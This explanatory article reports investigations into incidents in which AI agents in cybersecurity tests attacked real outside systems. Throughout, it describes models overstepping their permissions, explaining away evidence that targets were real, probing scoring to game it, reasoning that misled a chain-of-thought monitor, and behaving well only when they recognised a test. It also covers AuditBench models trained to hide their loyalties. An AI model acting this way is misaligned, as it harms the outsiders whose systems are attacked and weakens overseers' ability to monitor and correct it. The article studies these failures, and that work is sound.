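The model's answers also depended on how the investigators asked. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. The difference is small, but who will read an answer has no bearing on whether a server is real. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to saying that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

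In the most useful experiments, just before the model committed to its plan, the investigators added signs that the system was real, then let the model continue. The model then said that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. Yet it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. If both figures describe the same set of runs, then in at least about a third of them the model both said that the target might be real and acted against it. So the July explanation must be incomplete. If the model had attacked only because it was confident that nothing was real, it should have attacked less often when it lost that confidence.

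Mythos 5's beliefs about the target still seem to have made some difference. When the investigators added a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. An agent completely indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to stop. Mythos 5 seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain the target was real, and to have explained away weaker evidence.

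Momentum may have been part of the cause. When the investigators reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. One tool translates the numbers inside the network into short English descriptions. For 234 actions, the model's text described the environment as simulated. In 19% of these, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. The company treats this as weak evidence, because the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details. Some descriptions also described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

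The investigators found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, so if misalignment requires knowledge, the case is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. Suppose the colleague deleted the file after seeing several notes that people still used it, each time telling herself that the note must be out of date. She might sincerely deny knowing that the file mattered, but her ignorance wouldn't excuse her, because she produced it herself.

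A model's account of its own motives in its chain of thought can mislead an automated monitor as well as a person. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### How the other models differed

The second model was an internal research system. The test had automatically shut down its target. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It decided it was inside a complete replica, attacked outsiders' machines, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

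Replays suggest that the model stopped partly by luck, although stopping looks like a sign of good character. When replayed from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If the runs in which it carried on would have continued the same way, more time would have helped much less. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

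The research model still had a better case than Mythos 5. When the investigators replaced the real company's name with an invented one, the model never backed off, so the signs of a real victim had made some difference. When they let it abandon the task without a penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding that its target was gone. Whenever they suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly admitted this.

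Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, reducing the share of runs in which the model acted against it from 69% to 67%. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and most of those runs involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

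These edits identify the belief behind the attack much better than the attack itself does. They also show what the model did wrong, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the investigators asked it who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's systems, it always admitted that it had none.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end it, but the command for doing so failed because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the other three. A later search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

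| Model | How it described its targets | What made it stop in replays | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Unambiguous evidence that they were real | Most worrying: ignored strong evidence |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a company | A statement in its own reasoning that they were real | Biased, but showed some concern about real harm |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Being told that it had no permission | Reckless, but responsive to authorisation |
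| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | No replays yet | Less worrying: repeatedly tried to stop |

In the July explanation, the first three models all had the same motive. They had done similar things in similar tests, but a warning that would have stopped Opus 4.7 might have done little to stop Mythos 5.

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the bias in the models' training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of forcing its way past an obstacle. The company released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such training scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Researchers can't use this kind of comparison to trace a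 person's bad habit, because they can't raise the same person twice.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had taken part and exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so METR could read what they had written to one another.

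Both motives would lead to the same intrusion, and neither would justify it. But they suggest different precautions. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that was trying to find out how it would be scored.

Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of this attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did in 38% of runs after the company had deliberately trained it to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. This result supports the idea that a habit of chasing scores can lead to such attacks. It doesn't show that the habit caused the original attack, because OpenAI's agents had different training and a much harder task.

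### How far replay can settle a motive

Replaying an incident exactly is difficult because the investigator needs the full record and the state of the files, and any outside website may have changed since. Anthropic used another Claude model to imitate the missing responses. Most of its replays also started partway through, so the model under investigation had already read a long record of its own misbehaviour. The momentum effect suggests that this alone could make it continue misbehaving. Comparisons between edited and unedited replays are more reliable than the absolute rates, because both kinds of replay start with the same record.

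Investigators also have no confession or later discovery to check their answers against. *Model Incrimination* relies instead on separate experiments that point to the same explanation, which helps only if the experiments don't share a flaw. For instance, the answer Kimi K2 Thinking gave as an outsider was evidence against a misunderstanding. But the fresh copies of Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence very differently from the model in the middle of its task, so an outsider's answer may not reveal what the working model misunderstood.

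One remedy is to practise on models whose faults are already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess when asked. Investigators can try their methods on these models and check whether their conclusions are right. Success would be only partly reassuring, because a fault that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

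Tools for reading a model's internal activity might eventually provide a more independent check, but results so far are mixed. Anthropic asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the record. This is a good reason to give the internal evidence about Mythos 5 less weight than the replays.

We also do not know whether a model has motives in the way a person does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says one part of a network might drive an act while another part represents it as wrong. It proposes calling a simple factor a motive if it helps explain what the model does in many situations. By this standard, Kimi K2 Thinking was lazy, whether or not it felt any reluctance. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much bad behaviour to something like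 subconscious drives combined with motivated reasoning, rather than to a coherent plan, but still considers it a serious problem. Some errors may not even come from a stable drive. Researchers at Anthropic measure how much a model's errors repeat and how much they vary at random. A purely random error would tell us little about what the model tends to pursue.

It is also harder to learn from a test that the model can recognise. In Anthropic's later simulations of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. An investigator can't easily tell whether such a model would behave well in the real world or would again mistake it for a simulation. A model that wanted to appear safe could also behave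 well whenever it noticed a test, like the bad colleague who leaves ordinary files alone until the client list appears.

Finally, developers are judging their own models. A company has an interest in finding that a harmful act came from a faulty setting or a habit it has already trained away. Anthropic's July explanation was more comfortable for the company than its September one, and Anthropic reached it quickly by relying on what its own model said. The September account is more credible partly because it is less flattering. Anthropic also released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so others can check its analysis. But it still chose which experiments to run and used AI models to classify most of the results. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to further records and to employees who may share confidential information.
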